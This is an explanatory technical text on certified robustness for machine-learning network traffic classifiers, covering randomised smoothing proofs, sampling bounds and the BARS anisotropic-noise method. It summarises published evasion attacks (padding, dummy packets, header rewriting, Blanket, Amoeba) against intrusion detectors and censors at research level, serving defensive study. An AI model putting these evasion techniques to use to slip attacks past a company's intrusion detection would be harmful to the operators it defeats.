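# Certified robustness for learning-based network traffic analysis

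## Traffic classifiers and how attackers alter traffic

Learning-based network traffic analysis uses trained models to infer what a network connection is for from the observable pattern of its packets. A company may run such a model at the edge of its network to detect intrusions, and a government may run one to block software that evades its censorship. Someone who wants a connection mislabelled can often achieve this by making its packets longer, delaying them or adding extra ones. Certified robustness addresses this weakness by proving, for a given connection, that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's label.

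Older tools compared packets' port numbers and contents with known patterns. Encryption protocols such as TLS 1.3 hide the contents, and Seok and Sohn point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Pre-trained Deep Learning Models for Encrypted Traffic Analysis* that attackers can encrypt too. But encryption does little to disguise the size, direction and timing of packets. The usual unit of analysis is therefore the flow, which is the packets exchanged in one network connection, seen as a sequence of sizes, directions and times.

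In *Amoeba*, Liu, Diallo and Patras (2023) trained six classifiers to separate ordinary web browsing from traffic on Tor, a network that relays encrypted traffic through several machines to hide who is talking to whom. All six reached an accuracy of at least 0.99. Tor sends data in fixed-size cells, so most of its packets come in multiples of 536 bytes, and a model can detect this pattern without access to the packets' contents.

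### How a flow reaches the model

One option is to reduce the traffic to summary statistics, as the intrusion detector described in *Kitsune* (2018) does. Whenever a packet arrives, the detector updates 115 statistics about recent traffic from the same sender and between the same two machines. These are 23 quantities, such as weighted packet counts, means and standard deviations, each computed over five time windows from 100 milliseconds to one minute. The statistics go to a set of small autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress their input and then rebuild it. The autoencoders are trained only on normal traffic, so they rebuild unusual traffic badly, and a large enough error raises an alert.

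*BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies Kitsune and two other models that work on feature vectors. CADE is an autoencoder that flags traffic belonging to no class in its training data, and ACID is a clustering network that sorts traffic into known classes. A fourth model, kFP, feeds statistics to a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. *Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam, Juarez and colleagues, 2018) reports that kFP's most useful features are packet counts.

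Statistics discard most of the order in which packets arrived, but a model can keep it by taking the packet sequence itself as input. The network that Sirinam and colleagues built, the basis of what later work calls DFNet, takes a list of +1s and −1s for outgoing and incoming packets. It is a convolutional network, which slides many small filters along the list to detect local patterns. It identified which of 95 websites a Tor user was visiting 98.3% of the time. Whisper, which Fu, Li and colleagues (2021) present in *Realtime Robust Malicious Traffic Detection via Frequency Domain Analysis*, also takes a sequence as input, consisting of packet lengths, protocol types and the time gaps between packets. It encodes each packet as one number, cuts the list into short frames, applies a Fourier transform to each frame, and flags traffic whose frequencies lie far from the clusters that normal traffic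 forms.

The newest models take raw bytes as input. *Yet Another Traffic Classifier* (Zhao, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) introduces YaTC, which arranges a flow's bytes in a matrix and passes the matrix to a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The transformer is pre-trained on unlabelled traffic to fill in hidden parts of the matrix, and then needs only a little labelled data. TrafficFormer is another pre-trained transformer for raw bytes.

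### An example flow

A constructed example, which later sections reuse, illustrates the differences. An intruder tries stolen passwords on a company's web login page over a single encrypted connection. Each attempt takes three outgoing packets of 500 bytes from the intruder and two incoming packets of 200 bytes from the server. After 20 attempts, the flow has 100 packets, 60 outgoing and 40 incoming, spaced 20 milliseconds apart. It carries 38,000 bytes in 1.98 seconds.

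A classifier can represent this flow by statistics, such as its mean packet size of 380 bytes and standard deviation of 147 bytes. It can also use the sequence of packet directions, which is +1, +1, +1, −1, −1 repeated twenty times, or the raw bytes. ET-BERT, a transformer that Seok and Sohn examine, takes 128 raw bytes from each of five consecutive packets. If those are the first five packets in the flow, the input covers one of the twenty login attempts.

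In an evasion attack, an intruder alters traffic so that the classifier mislabels it but the traffic still works as intended. In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of alteration. Additive perturbations change the values of existing packets by adding padding bytes or delay. Dummy packet insertion adds packets with no useful content, which changes the length of the sequence.

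| Alteration | Summary statistics | Packet sequence | Raw bytes, first five packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bytes of padding on every outgoing packet | Mean size rises from 380 to 440 bytes, standard deviation from 147 to 196 | 60 sizes change, no directions | Little changes if the padding sits at the end |
| 30 ms of extra delay before ten outgoing packets | Duration rises from 1.98 to 2.28 s, mean gap from 20 to 23 ms | Ten gaps change | Almost nothing changes |
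| One 500-byte outgoing dummy after the third packet | Packet count rises from 100 to 101, mean size from 380 to 381 bytes | 97 packets move back one place, and 39 of the first 100 directions flip | The dummy takes fourth place and pushes the fifth packet out |

The dummy packet barely changes the mean, but the old and new sequences differ in direction at 39 positions. Any distance measure that sums these differences will count one extra packet as a large change.

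Padding cannot fool a model that uses only packet directions, as Liu and colleagues note, because a longer packet still travels in the same direction. It also has little effect on a byte model if the attacker puts it in the wrong place. In *Adversarial Pre-Padding*, Jing, Fan and colleagues (2025) appended random bytes to the ends of packets, and ET-BERT still classified about 98% of them correctly. When they cut packets short to find out which bytes mattered, the first 32 were enough for an accuracy above 99% on both datasets they tried.

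They therefore moved the changes to the front of each packet. Their method rewrites header fields, such as the sequence number and window size, and inserts bytes just before the payload. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the bytes. Accuracy fell from over 99% to as low as 25.68%, but a matching module at the other end has to restore each packet before the application can use it. Two cooperating parties can arrange this, but the company's server will not undo the changes for the password-guessing intruder.

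### What an attacker can and cannot change

An altered flow matters only if someone could send it. Jin and Apostolaki (2025), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, call such inputs realisable. Realisable inputs are harder to find than adversarial images, because an attacker can adjust each pixel of an image separately.

Liu and colleagues write the main constraints down. Let packet $i$ have size $p_i$ and follow the previous packet after a gap $\phi_i$. The attacker may send it as $k_i$ packets with sizes $\tilde p_{i,1}, \dots, \tilde p_{i,k_i}$ and gaps $\tilde\phi_{i,1}, \dots, \tilde\phi_{i,k_i}$, provided that

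$$\sum_{j=1}^{k_i} \tilde p_{i,j} \ge p_i, \qquad \tilde\phi_{i,1} \ge \phi_i, \qquad \tilde\phi_{i,j} \ge 0.$$

Every original byte must still get through, and no packet can leave before the data in it exists. Sizes and delays can therefore only grow, except that splitting a packet produces smaller ones, whose total size still cannot be less than the original.

Packets also have a maximum size. Liu and colleagues use a maximum of 1,460 bytes for traffic at the TCP level, so each 500-byte packet in the example can take up to 960 bytes of padding. A full packet can only be split.

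The constraints set no upper limit on how much an attacker can change the traffic. Research on adversarial images limits the size of a change because the picture must still look the same to a person. A padded flow keeps its meaning as long as the receiver gets the same message, however much padding is added. Attackers would rather use less bandwidth and wait less, but Liu and colleagues treat these as preferences rather than hard limits. The attack itself may impose a limit. For example, a flood of packets meant to overwhelm a server is less effective if the sender spaces the packets out.

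The intruder in the example controls the size and timing of the 60 outgoing packets, but the 40 replies come from the company's server. Altering traffic in one direction can still greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *Defending against Traffic Analysis Attacks with Flexible In-Network Obfuscation*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) alter only what a user sends, and this cut classifiers' accuracy by up to 95.89%. They break real packets into fragments, which the destination routinely reassembles, and add fake packets with a hop limit so low that routers discard them on the way. Some routers send back an error message when they discard a packet, which partly disguises the incoming traffic as well.

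### Blanket, Amoeba and Prism

Yan and colleagues test classifiers against three published attacks, each standing for a different way of choosing the alterations.

Blanket is the usual name for the attack in Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2020), *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations*. It trains a generative network $G$ that turns a random number $z$ into a set of changes without any information about the flow to which they will apply. That makes it usable on live traffic, where nobody knows the next packet in advance. Training looks for the generator that solves

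$$\max_G \; \mathbb{E}_z \Big[ \sum_x \ell\big(f(M(x, G(z))),\, f(x)\big) \Big],$$

where $x$ runs over sample flows, $f$ is the classifier and $\ell$ measures how far its output has moved from the original label. The function $M$ keeps the result legal. It caps the added bytes and delays, leaves the directions of existing packets alone, and shifts later packets along when the attack inserts a dummy. The attacker needs the classifier's parameters for training, though the changes often work on other models too. With 10% extra bandwidth, Nasr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of leading website-fingerprinting models by 90%.

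Amoeba needs less information, only whether the censor blocked each flow. This assumes an attacker who can send many trial flows and observe which ones are blocked. Its reinforcement-learning agent handles one packet at a time, choosing a size and an extra delay based on everything sent so far. Training rewards the agent when the classifier lets the flow pass and penalizes it for padding, splitting and delay. Across six classifiers and two kinds of traffic, about 94% of the altered flows got through on average, but on Tor traffic, padding made up between 39% and 65% of the bytes, depending on the classifier.

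Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed Prism to protect privacy in real time against models that analyse how traffic unfolds. Yan and colleagues class it as explicit modelling. Broadly, such an attack uses a stated model of how traffic behaves to choose its changes, whereas Blanket and Amoeba use a network trained against a classifier.

The attackers in Blanket and Amoeba can shape traffic in both directions, which many real intruders, such as the password guesser, cannot do. Nasr and colleagues place Blanket's software at both the user's end and the first Tor relay, and Liu and colleagues assume machines on both sides of the censor for Amoeba.

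### Whose side the classifier is on

All three attacks began as tools for privacy or for avoiding censorship. Nasr and colleagues state that their "adversary" need not be malicious, and may be a Tor relay protecting its users from a provider trying to identify them. The user in Liu and colleagues' work wants to reach a blocked website. The same mathematics applies when an intruder tries to evade a hospital's classifier. Making a classifier harder to evade helps its operator, which may be a censor.

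The same field also shows why tests against known opponents give weak assurance. Here the roles are reversed, because the classifier belongs to an eavesdropper and altering the traffic is the defence. WTF-PAD, a scheme that sends dummy packets when a connection is quiet, had held the best existing classifiers below 30% accuracy, and Tor's developers were seriously considering it. Sirinam and colleagues then tested a new neural network against WTF-PAD and got over 90% accuracy. The defence had not changed, so its earlier results had reflected the limits of the classifiers available at the time.

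Padding alone has remained a weak defence. In research summarised by the anti-censorship project Lantern (2026), a recent classifier with unlimited training scored between 93.5% and 95.9% against three padding-only schemes, compared with 96.5% on unprotected traffic.

Another defense, Walkie-Talkie, held up better. It pads traffic until visits to different websites produce the same features, and the new network reached only 49.7% accuracy against it, close to the theoretical maximum. Because no classifier can tell identical inputs apart, the designers' argument for the defense also covered classifiers that did not exist yet.

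The WTF-PAD problem also affects people who defend classifiers. Nasr and colleagues adapted several defences from image recognition and found them ineffective against their own attack, Blanket. Training the classifier on examples from Blanket worked better, but this result also covers only one attack. Similarly, Fu and colleagues measured Whisper's accuracy of around 90% under evasion on the particular mixtures of harmless packets they injected. These results measure empirical robustness, and an attacker who has read the paper can try a different attack.

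Yan and colleagues describe certified robustness as a response to these threats. A certificate covers every alteration inside a stated region, including those no one has thought of. But someone has to define that region in advance, and the constraints on real traffic set no upper limit on the number of dummy packets an attacker can send or the length of a delay.

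## How randomised smoothing turns noise into a guarantee

Randomised smoothing can supply such a region for almost any classifier, because it uses only the classifier's labels. The operator makes many copies of a flow, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and keeps the most common label. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, a short calculation gives a distance within which no change to the flow can alter the winning label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the standard proof and tests the method on images, but the proof does not require the inputs to be images.

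### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

Let $x$ be a list of $d$ numbers that describes a flow, such as its packet sizes, and let $f$ be the base classifier, the trained model as it stands. The basic method adds independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number, although some traffic methods use different levels for different features. The smoothed classifier $g$ is then

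$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

In words, $g(x)$ is the label that $f$ is most likely to give to a noisy copy of $x$.

The guarantee covers only $g$, and $f$ may still be fragile. Even if $f$ changes its label when a single packet grows by one byte, the certificate for $g$ holds as long as $f$ gives most noisy copies the same label. An operator who certifies $g$ but runs $f$ alone to save time therefore has no guarantee. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, also distinguishes methods that certify a network directly from randomised methods that certify an averaged classifier.

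A certificate can also hold for a wrong label. If $g$ labels the password guesser's flow as ordinary browsing, the certificate only proves that nearby flows get the same wrong label. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, which counts a test input only if its label is correct and its certified radius is large enough.

The radius in the basic method is a Euclidean, or $\ell_2$, distance. A change $\delta$ has length $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}$. Suppose the operator describes the 100-packet flow by its packet sizes, each divided by the maximum of 1,460 bytes. Adding 100 bytes to each of the 60 outgoing packets, or 6,000 bytes in total, moves the flow by $\sqrt{60} \times 100/1460 \approx 0.53$. Adding 960 bytes to just one of them moves it by 0.66, which is a larger change even though it adds less padding overall.

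On live traffic, the operator receives only the altered flow. This distance is the same in both directions, so a certificate computed around the altered flow also covers the original if the change was small enough. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that insertion lacks this symmetry, because undoing an insertion takes a deletion.

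### Deriving the certified radius

Suppose there are two labels, "attack" and "benign", and $f$ labels noisy copies $X = x + \varepsilon$ of the flow $x$ as "attack" with probability at least $p_A > \tfrac12$. If the intruder adds a change $\delta$ to the flow, its noisy copies become $Y = x + \delta + \varepsilon$. The smoothed label is still "attack" if $\mathbb{P}(f(Y) = \text{attack}) > \tfrac12$.

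The operator knows almost nothing about $f$ beyond $p_A$. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider every classifier consistent with $p_A$ and find the one least likely to output "attack" on $Y$. If even that classifier outputs "attack" more than half the time on $Y$, so does the real $f$.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about telling two probability distributions apart, identifies this worst case. Let $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ be the densities of $X$ and $Y$. Collect the points that are least typical of $Y$ relative to $X$,

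$$S = \left\{ z : \frac{\mu_Y(z)}{\mu_X(z)} \le t \right\},$$

and choose $t$ so that $\mathbb{P}(X \in S) = p_A$. A classifier that says "attack" exactly on $S$ meets the condition on $X$ and gives "attack" the smallest possible probability on $Y$. To see why, try to do worse by taking some points out of $S$ and putting in points from outside, while keeping the total probability under $X$ the same. Every point outside $S$ carries more than $t$ units of $Y$-probability for each unit of $X$-probability, and every point inside carries at most $t$. The swap can only help "attack". In symbols,

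$$\mathbb{P}(f(Y)=\text{attack}) - \mathbb{P}(Y \in S) \;\ge\; t\,\big[\mathbb{P}(f(X)=\text{attack}) - \mathbb{P}(X \in S)\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

For Gaussian noise the ratio of densities is

$$\frac{\mu_Y(z)}{\mu_X(z)} = \exp\!\left( \frac{\delta^{T}(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} \right).$$

The point $z$ enters only through $\delta^T(z-x)$, which measures how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of the attack. All points with the same ratio therefore lie on a flat surface at right angles to $\delta$, and $S$ is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of such a surface:

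$$S = \{ z : \delta^{T}(z-x) \le \sigma \|\delta\|_2\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A) \}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The worst possible base classifier thus has a straight boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attack.

What remains is a one-dimensional calculation. Under $X$, the quantity $\delta^T(X-x)$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma\|\delta\|_2$, which gives $S$ its probability of $p_A$. Moving to $Y$ raises the mean by $\|\delta\|_2^2$, so

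$$\mathbb{P}(Y \in S) = \Phi\!\left( \Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma} \right).$$

This exceeds one half exactly when the expression inside the brackets is positive. The smoothed classifier therefore keeps its label for every change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius is 0.06 when $p_A$ is 0.6, 0.32 when it is 0.9 and 0.58 when it is 0.99. The 100 bytes of padding on every outgoing packet amount to a distance of 0.53, so the base classifier must label more than 98.3% of noisy copies correctly for the guarantee to cover them.

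When there are more than two labels, let $p_B$ be the probability of the runner-up. The same argument, applied once to each label, gives $R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$. Most implementations replace $p_B$ with its upper bound, $1 - p_A$, which brings back the simpler formula. Cohen and colleagues found that this shortcut loses little on images, where one runner-up usually takes most of the remaining votes. But it certifies nothing when $p_A$ is one half or less, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes. A classifier choosing among 95 websites could easily give the winner 45% and the runner-up 20%, in which case the full formula yields a radius of 0.36$\sigma$ while the shortcut yields none.

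Earlier proofs, including a 2019 one by Lécuyer and colleagues based on differential privacy, gave smaller radii. The radius $R$ cannot be enlarged without more information about $f$, because for any change longer than $R$, the half-space classifier matches the observed probabilities but its smoothed prediction changes. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) later derived the same radius from a sharper form of differential privacy.

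For a particular $f$, however, the true safe distance may be far larger than the certified radius, so a small certified radius is not evidence that an attack exists. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose smoothed version gives the same label everywhere, even though the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

### Estimating the vote from a finite sample

For a neural network nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so the operator has to estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues do this in two stages:

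1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and note the most common label.
2. Draw a fresh batch of $N$ copies and count how many, $k$, receive that label.
3. From $k$ and $N$, compute a lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ that the true $p_A$ will exceed with probability at least $1-\alpha$.
4. If $\underline{p_A} > \tfrac12$, return the label and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise abstain.

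The estimate uses a fresh batch because the label that came first in one batch may have led partly by chance, and counting the same votes again would bias the estimate upward.

The lower bound is usually the one that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934:

$$\underline{p_A} = \inf\{\, p : \mathbb{P}(\mathrm{Bin}(N,p) \ge k) > \alpha \,\}.$$

The lower confidence bound on $p_A$, the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, excludes each value so low that $k$ or more votes for that label would occur with probability $\alpha$ or less. Suppose 900 of 1,000 copies are classified as "attack" and $\alpha$ is 0.001. The bound is then about 0.87, and with $\sigma = 0.25$ the radius is 0.28. If the operator knew that $p_A$ was exactly 0.9, the radius would be 0.32.

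The failure probability $\alpha$ applies to each input separately. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, an operator who certifies a million flows could expect up to 1,000 radii that are too large. Research papers mostly ignore this when they report certified accuracy, and Cohen and colleagues found on 500 images that correcting for it made a negligible difference. This probability also holds only if the attacker cannot predict the noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues allow the attacker to know the whole model but require the defender to draw new noise for every query.

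The smoothed classifier abstains unless $\underline{p_A}$ is above one half. With 200 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, this requires at least 123 copies to agree. With 10,000, about 51.6% is enough. An operator who needs a label but no radius can use a test that takes less computation, which checks whether the leading label beat the runner-up by more than chance would explain. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, this test abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Correct answers rose only from 65% to 69% between 100 and 10,000 copies, so most of the additional images that received a label were misclassified.

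For intrusion detection, abstention leaves a gap in the guarantee. The theorem guarantees that $g$ keeps its label up to the radius, but the vote may be almost tied near the edge. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can target this region to make the sampled classifier abstain at a high rate. If the company lets unclassified flows through, the intruder can get past the detector without changing $g$'s label.

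### Noisy copies that no network could send

Gaussian noise can turn a real packet size into an impossible one. In the scaled example, a $\sigma$ of 0.25 amounts to 365 bytes, and about 29% of the noisy sizes for the server's 200-byte packets are negative. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that discarding copies with impossible values before the vote can invalidate the certificate.

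The proof bounds the probability that a noisy copy lands in a fixed set. If a filter discards nine copies in ten and the model labels 90% of the survivors "attack", then only 9% of all copies both survive and receive that label. The share that survives may also change as the flow moves. In one example, a filter keeps only copies that the model classifies with more than 90% confidence, and the ordinary formula wrongly gives a radius of 0.19 when the label changes at a distance of 0.10.

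Their general remedy is to keep the discarded copies in the denominator, which gives exactly 0.10 in that example. They also prove that the ordinary formula stays valid when the filter accepts a fixed convex set, such as all sizes between zero and the maximum. That helps little here, because with 40 server packets practically every copy contains a negative size. Clipping negative sizes to zero is simpler and always safe, because the clipping counts as part of $f$. These results don't cover a filter that depends on the flow itself, such as one that accepts only sizes at least as large as the originals.

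### How the number of copies caps the radius

Suppose all $N$ copies receive the same label. The Clopper–Pearson bound is then $\alpha^{1/N}$, because a label with that probability would win every vote with probability exactly $\alpha$. No outcome can do better, so no radius can exceed $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/N})$, even for a classifier that gives the same answer to every possible input. For $\alpha = 0.001$ the limits are:

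| Copies $N$ | Highest possible $\underline{p_A}$ | Largest radius | Largest radius at $\sigma = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50$\sigma$ | 0.38 |
| 200 | 0.966 | 1.83$\sigma$ | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46$\sigma$ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20$\sigma$ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81$\sigma$ | 0.95 |

With 200 copies, the operator cannot certify the flow against 100 bytes of padding on each outgoing packet, a distance of 0.53, however good the model is. Just over 400 copies would suffice if all of them received the same label. Beyond that, the number needed rises steeply, and doubling the cap from 0.46 to 0.91 takes about 53,000 copies.

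These sample sizes matter when interpreting published results. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 copies at $\sigma = 0.25$, and its accuracy under attack was up to 30 percentage points above its certified accuracy. The paper attributes the gap to a conservative bound. The cap probably explains part of the gap, but the attacks were also designed against a different model, and accuracy under attack was measured only on inputs that the classifier had already got right.

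The sample size can even change which of two models looks better. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compares two classifiers on a balanced two-label test. One always gives the same answer, so it is right half the time, and the other correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input. The constant classifier has the higher average certified radius with 50 or 200 copies per input, but the lower one with 100.

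Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that reducing computation by using 10 to 100 times fewer noisy copies commonly shrinks the certified radius by only about 20%. Inputs with near-unanimous votes lose more, because going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 lowers the largest radius that can be certified by 35%.

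Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, tightens the Clopper–Pearson bound by adding a random number to the calculation. This removes the slack in the standard bound, which is stricter than $\alpha$ requires for most values of $p_A$ because $N$ votes have only $N+1$ possible outcomes. Voráček also replaces the fixed sample size with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once. The operator can then stop drawing copies as soon as the answer is clear, which may be after ten. With the standard bound, drawing more copies after a disappointing result would break the guarantee, because the first test has already used up the permitted failure probability.

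Zargarbashi and colleagues weaken the guarantee. Without training a new model, they tune a rule that needs little computation on a sample of ordinary inputs, so that it wrongly approves, on average, at most a chosen share of future inputs (5% in their main test). At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, it certified 56% of images, compared with 70% for full smoothing. The limit is not guaranteed for each class separately, which seems a serious weakness for intrusion detection because all the wrong approvals could fall on one type of attack, and an intruder could choose that type.

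### Noise, clean accuracy and training

For a fixed $p_A$, the radius $R$ grows in proportion to $\sigma$. But $p_A$ falls as $\sigma$ grows, because noise destroys the information that the classifier relies on. At $\sigma = 0.25$, for example, the 300-byte difference between the intruder's packets and the server's is smaller than one standard deviation of the noise.

Cohen and colleagues measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The column for radius 0 gives clean accuracy.

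| Noise $\sigma$ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros appear because the sample size caps the radius that can be certified. For $\sigma = 0.25$ the cap is 0.95, just below the table's 1.0 column. The other entries show a conflict between robustness and accuracy, since the noise level that certifies the most images at radius 1.5 misclassifies more than half of all images even without an attack.

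Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, ease the conflict by choosing $\sigma$ separately for each input. Because an attacker might then try to alter the choice of $\sigma$, they smooth and certify that choice as well. The final radius is the smaller of the radii certified for the choice of $\sigma$ and for the classification, and the two failure probabilities add up. Prediction takes about 60% more computation. On CIFAR-10, at radii between 0.5 and 1.0, they certified between 15.6% and 20% more images than earlier methods that vary the noise.

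Randomised smoothing works only if the base classifier can handle noisy inputs. In a space with many dimensions, Gaussian noise almost always moves an input well away from where it started. With 100 packet sizes and $\sigma = 0.25$, a typical noisy copy lies about 2.5 away from the original flow, several times further than any radius in the example. Training only on clean flows gives the model no examples of such inputs. The usual remedy is noise-augmented training, which adds fresh noise to every training example at the same $\sigma$ used for smoothing. Cohen and colleagues got worse results when the training and smoothing noise levels differed, especially when the training noise was too low.

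Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, found that smoothing was ineffective without this training, and that the training alone, with no vote, made models harder to attack. Some of a smoothed classifier's resistance in tests may therefore come from its training, though only the vote provides a proof. The training also helps explain the loss of clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues prove that beyond a certain noise level, a model can no longer fit some patterns in its training data.

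Outside image classification, the benefit of noisy training is less certain. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) smoothed two models that predict the paths of cars, but did not compute certificates. On recordings from German roundabouts, smoothing with position noise of 0.25 metres reduced one model's average error under the strongest attack from 6.3 metres to 2.7, and training on noise reduced it to 1.7. For the other model, with noise on the steering and acceleration inputs, training on noise increased the error both with and without an attack.

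Another option is to leave the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it. Sun, Mao and Vechev do this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Traffic classifiers would need a comparable model trained on network flows.

### Why not verify the network directly?

Randomised smoothing gives a statistical guarantee, and only for a modified classifier. Deterministic verifiers avoid both drawbacks. Exact verifiers turn the network into a system of constraints and search for an altered input that changes the label. If the search finds no such input, none exists. But Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations.

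Linear-relaxation methods, such as the CROWN family, scale further. They enclose each non-linear step between two linear functions and carry the resulting bounds from layer to layer. If the bounds on the final scores separate the winning label from the rest, that label is certified. The bounds tend to loosen with each layer, and every new type of layer requires its own rules.

In a test on CIFAR-10, a smoothed 20-layer network had higher certified accuracy than a network certified with CROWN. The comparison was uneven because CROWN's network had only seven layers. Deterministic methods have since improved and now work on ImageNet. Zargarbashi and colleagues cite one that certifies 35% of images correctly at a radius of 0.14 with a single run of the network. Smoothing reached 56% on a different architecture, but needed 2,000 runs per image.

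In traffic analysis, the variety of models is a bigger obstacle than their size. A relaxation method would need separate bounds for Kitsune's autoencoders, kFP's decision trees, Whisper's clusters and YaTC's transformer, whereas smoothing needs only their output labels. Standard CROWN-style bounds and standard Gaussian noise can't handle an added dummy packet, because both assume that the altered flow has as many entries as the original. But smoothing can replace Gaussian noise with another kind of randomness, such as deleting packets at random.

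## Robustness regions over flow statistics

Kitsune, CADE and ACID describe traffic by a fixed list of statistics. A dummy packet changes the values in the list but not its length, so an operator can smooth these classifiers with ordinary additive noise. The basic method adds the same amount of noise to every statistic, which is a problem because the statistics have different units.

### Why a ball suits pixels but not flow statistics

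Every pixel in an image measures brightness on the same scale, so a change of 0.1 means much the same in each. It is therefore reasonable for a ball-shaped certificate to set the same limit for every pixel.

A vector of flow statistics mixes durations, byte counts, packet counts and flags. Engineers usually rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1, but this doesn't make the features comparable. Suppose the longest flow in the training data lasted 120 seconds and the largest packet had 1,460 bytes. A change of 0.1 would mean 12 seconds of duration, which is six times the length of the password guesser's whole flow, but only 146 bytes of mean packet size. A flag that is either 0 or 1 can't change by 0.1 at all.

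The classifier also depends on some features more than others. If small changes in packet size affect a detector's output but changes in duration don't, the operator has to keep the noise low enough for packet size. With the same noise on every feature, the certificate then covers only equally small changes in duration, although far larger ones would not affect the output.

### From a ball to an ellipsoid

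An operator can instead use anisotropic noise, which means a different amount for each feature. Let $z$ be standard Gaussian noise, and let feature $i$ receive the noise $w_i z_i$, where $w_i$ is a positive weight. In BARS, the framework that Wang and colleagues built for traffic classifiers, Theorem 1 guarantees that the smoothed label stays the same for every change $\delta$ with

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\delta_i}{w_i}\right)^2} < r, \qquad r = \Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

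The proof rescales each feature $i$ to units of $w_i$, which makes the noise equal in every direction, so the certificate from Cohen and colleagues applies unchanged. Converting back to the original units stretches the certified ball into an ellipsoid.

The dimension-wise radius $r_i$ is the largest change to feature $i$ anywhere in the region. For the ellipsoid it equals $w_i r$, and an attacker can reach it only by leaving every other feature alone. Wang and colleagues summarise the region by the average of these values,

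$$R = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} r_i = \frac{r}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i,$$

and call the average of $R$ over a dataset the mean robustness radius. Misclassified flows count as zero. If all the weights are equal, $R$ is the ordinary radius of the ball.

Real alterations rarely change only one statistic. When the password guesser adds 100 bytes to every outgoing packet, the mean packet size rises by 60 bytes and the standard deviation by 49. Suppose the dimension-wise radii are 70 bytes for the mean and 55 for the standard deviation. Each change is within its own radius, but $(60/70)^2 + (49/55)^2 \approx 1.53 > 1$, so the padded flow lies outside the ellipsoid.

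With $d$ features, an attacker who moves every feature to its individual limit reaches a scaled distance of $\sqrt{d}\,r$. To stay inside the region while moving every feature by the same fraction of its limit, the attacker must keep that fraction below $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is a tenth for 100 features.

### How BARS chooses the noise

Theorem 1 holds for any fixed weights, so the practical problem is to find good ones. The central component of boundary-adaptive randomized smoothing (BARS) is the Distribution Transformer, which converts standard Gaussian noise into noise suited to each feature.

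The linear version, BARS-L, multiplies the noise in feature $i$ by

$$w_i = t\,(w^S + w^I_i).$$

Here $w^S$ is common to all features, $w^I_i$ belongs to one feature, and $t$ sets the overall scale. None of them can be negative.

The general version, BARS-G, can also change the type of distribution. It computes

$$\Psi_i(z_i) = F_i^{-1}(\Phi(z_i)), \qquad F_i^{-1}(p) = t\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(w^S_k + w^I_{i,k}\big)H_k^{-1}(p).$$

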